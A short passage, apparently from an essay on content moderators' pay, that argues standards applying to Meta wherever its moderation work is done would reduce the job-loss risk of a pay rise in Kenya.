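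The objection is still serious for a large pay rise in one country, which could lead to job losses there. Rules that apply to a client wherever its work is done would reduce this risk. If Meta had to meet the same basic standards for its moderators everywhere, it would save less by leaving Nairobi. Kenya can't impose such rules on its own, and they wouldn't stop Meta from replacing moderators with software.
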